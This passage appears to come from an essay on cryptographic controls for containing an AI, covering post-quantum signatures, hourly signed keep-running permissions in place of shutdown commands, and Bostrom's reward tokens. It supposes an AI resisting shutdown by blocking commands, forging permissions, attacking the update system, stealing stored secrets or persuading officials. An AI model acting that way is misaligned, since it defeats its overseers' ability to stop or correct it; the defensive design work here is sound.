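| Sign with hash-based schemes | Premise 3, better algorithms | Signatures of several kilobytes |
| Combine schemes with unrelated mathematics | Premise 3, better algorithms | More code, and so more bugs |
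| Use one-time tags and split secrets for small critical tasks | Premise 2 | Storing and delivering secret material |
| Replace keys often | Premise 3, both parts | More handling, and a risk of outages |
| Make every scheme replaceable | The step from 4 to 5 | An update system that also needs protection |
| Add barriers that aren't cryptographic | The step from 4 to 5 | Staff, money and delay |

In 2024, NIST standardised SLH-DSA, a modern version of Lamport's hash-based signatures. Its signatures take up between about 8 and 50 kilobytes and signing is slow, but its security depends only on a hash function. Other practical schemes also depend on a hash function, because they hash a message before signing it, and they need a second assumption as well. More compact hash-based schemes exist, but the signer has to record which one-time keys it has used. Restoring an old backup could make the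 signer reuse a key, which might allow a forgery.

Operators who combine two schemes should use each to agree on a separate secret, then hash the two secrets together to make the key, so that an attacker has to break both schemes. They can easily make the mistake of encrypting the message separately under each scheme, which lets an attacker read it by breaking only the weaker one. For signatures, the machine should reject any command that doesn't carry a valid signature under both schemes.

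If two schemes each have a 5% chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. A 1% chance of a single discovery that breaks both would raise this to about 1.2%, so it matters a lot how closely the two schemes are related. Barak put lattices and error-correcting codes in the same broad family, which makes ML-KEM, based on lattices, and HQC, based on codes, a less varied pair than they appear. Operators who work in one building can do better by handing each other a 256-bit random key and hashing it together with the ML-KEM secret. A mathematical advance against public-key schemes then won't be enough to read their messages.

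CIRG also recommends combined schemes, and using the highest security level each application can support. It wants standards bodies to approve a wider range of public-key designs, even less efficient ones. But more choice isn't always safer. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve, so an obscure scheme should be used only alongside a well-studied one.

Replaceable schemes let an operator prepare for the possibility that one is broken. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. Hardware is often the obstacle. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.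 Large organisations also move slowly. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole change. An operator with five machines could switch in a day if somebody had already prepared and tested the replacement.

An AI would have good reason to attack the update system, because forging an instruction to switch to a weak cipher would be as useful as breaking a strong one. The machines should therefore accept such an instruction only if it is signed with the most conservative scheme available, which for now probably means hash-based signatures, and should refuse the old cipher after switching. In *Governable AI*, the public key used to approve new rules is built into the checker, so changing the signature scheme for those rules means installing a new checker. The signature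 scheme that protects the checker itself is even harder to change, so it should be the strongest in the system.

Operators may get no warning that a scheme has failed, as the secrecy about the December discoveries shows. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the companies' cryptography research and wants an early look at any future findings. An operator who waits for a public announcement before replacing a doubtful scheme could act too late.

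### How long a secret has to last

A secret that has to last for decades is at risk from improvements in computers and known attacks, and from the discovery of a completely new attack. These risks hardly affect a secret that expires in an hour.

Suppose an attacker starts with the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Each year its hardware becomes twice as fast, and small improvements to the attack halve the number of steps required. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of a discovery that breaks the scheme outright. The second column is measured in steps of the original attack.

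| How long the secret must last | Work the attacker can do | Chance of a discovery in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2⁸² steps | 1 in 870,000 |
| 1 year | 2⁹⁶ steps | 1% |
| 10 years | 2¹¹⁴ steps | 10% |
| 30 years | 2¹⁵⁴ steps | 26% |

On these assumptions, 128 bits of security would be plenty for an hour or even ten years, but not for thirty. A 256-bit key would be enough for the second column. The third column is a bigger problem for public-key schemes, because a longer key might not help against a new discovery.

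An encrypted AI is most vulnerable when someone has already stolen a copy. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Operators who encrypt an AI with a 256-bit symmetric key should avoid sending that key to anyone under a public-key scheme. For a backup they hope never to use, a one-time pad would remove the risk of an attacker breaking either the symmetric cipher or the public-key scheme.

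Replacing a signing key every hour doesn't help if the scheme is so weak that an attacker can find each new key within minutes. It does limit the damage from theft, and would have made the seven-year-old key stolen from Microsoft useless to the thief. Operators who learn of an attack on a signature scheme can also switch to another one, whereas switching encryption schemes doesn't protect data that has already been stolen.

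### Signed shutdown commands

If an off switch depends on a power controller obeying a signed command to halt, an AI that wants to keep running would block the command rather than forge it, and a signature can't guarantee delivery.

If the AI could block a shutdown command, the operators can instead require permission for it to keep running. The controller cuts the power every hour unless it receives fresh permission, so blocking the messages would shut the AI down. To keep running against the operators' wishes, the AI would have to forge a permission, which cryptography is good at preventing.

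The signing procedure from *Governable AI* suits containment well. Three of five officials must approve each permission on an offline computer, using keys stored in separate chips. Each permission carries a number and an expiry time, which the controller checks against its own clock, so the AI can't reuse an old one.

A one-time authentication tag would make forgery hopeless even for an AI with unlimited computation, and ten years of hourly tags would need only about 1.4 megabytes of secret numbers. But an AI that read these numbers from the controller's memory could make its own permissions. A hash-based signature doesn't have this weakness, though a sufficiently good attack on the hash function would allow forgery. If the controller requires both, the AI would have to steal the numbers and break the hash function to forge a permission.

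The main drawback is that a missed permission switches off an AI even if it was behaving well. Operators with a service to run would soon want to automate the signing, and the AI would then have to deceive a machine instead of three people. They could instead sign a day's permissions every morning, but an AI that got hold of them could keep running for up to a day after the operators changed their minds.

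This switch also controls only one power supply. It can't stop a copy of the AI that is already running somewhere else, and it won't help if the officials are persuaded to keep signing.

### Cryptographic reward tokens

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a way to use cryptography to motivate an AI to cooperate. Developers would build an AI whose ultimate goal is to receive secret numbers, called cryptographic reward tokens. They would generate the numbers before building the AI, hand them out at a steady rate while it cooperated, and store the rest where they could quickly destroy them if the AI tried to seize them. An AI that values an ordinary reward signal might take over the signal, but this AI couldn't get a number it didn't already have by taking over its own inputs.

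The scheme needs tokens that people can make and a superintelligence can't. Electrical noise or another physical source can supply random 256-bit numbers to serve as tokens, and the developers would build only the hash of each number into the AI. The AI could then recognise a token by hashing it, but would have to reverse a hash to produce one. A token every hour for ten years would require about 88,000 hashes, or 2.8 megabytes. Having this many hashes helps the AI a little, since it could reverse any of them, but an exhaustive search would still take about 2²⁴⁰ tries.

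The token scheme needs a hash function that nobody can reverse, but it remains secure even if somebody finds two inputs with the same hash. That is reassuring, because nobody has published a feasible way to reverse even MD5. Like public-key systems, though, the token scheme can't be secure against unlimited computation, since the AI could test every number until one passed.

This scheme is also much harder to replace than one used for a shutdown command. The hashes define what the AI wants, and an AI that wants one set of numbers has no reason to accept a different set. The hash function therefore has to stay secure for as long as the AI exists. The developers could guard against a break in one function by making each token a pair of random numbers and hashing one with SHA-256 and the other with SHA-3, which has a very different design, so that the AI would have to reverse both. If they hashed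 the same number with both functions instead, reversing either hash would usually reveal it.

The tokens would also give the AI a strong motive to look for a way to reverse hash functions, which would be worth more to it than anything its operators could offer. The operators would need to limit its hardware and watch for this kind of research. Even if the AI couldn't reverse the hashes, it could try to seize the stored tokens or persuade people to hand them over.

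Current training methods don't let developers specify an AI's ultimate goal this precisely. An AI that learned to value something slightly different, such as the approval that usually comes with a token, would not need to break the hash function.
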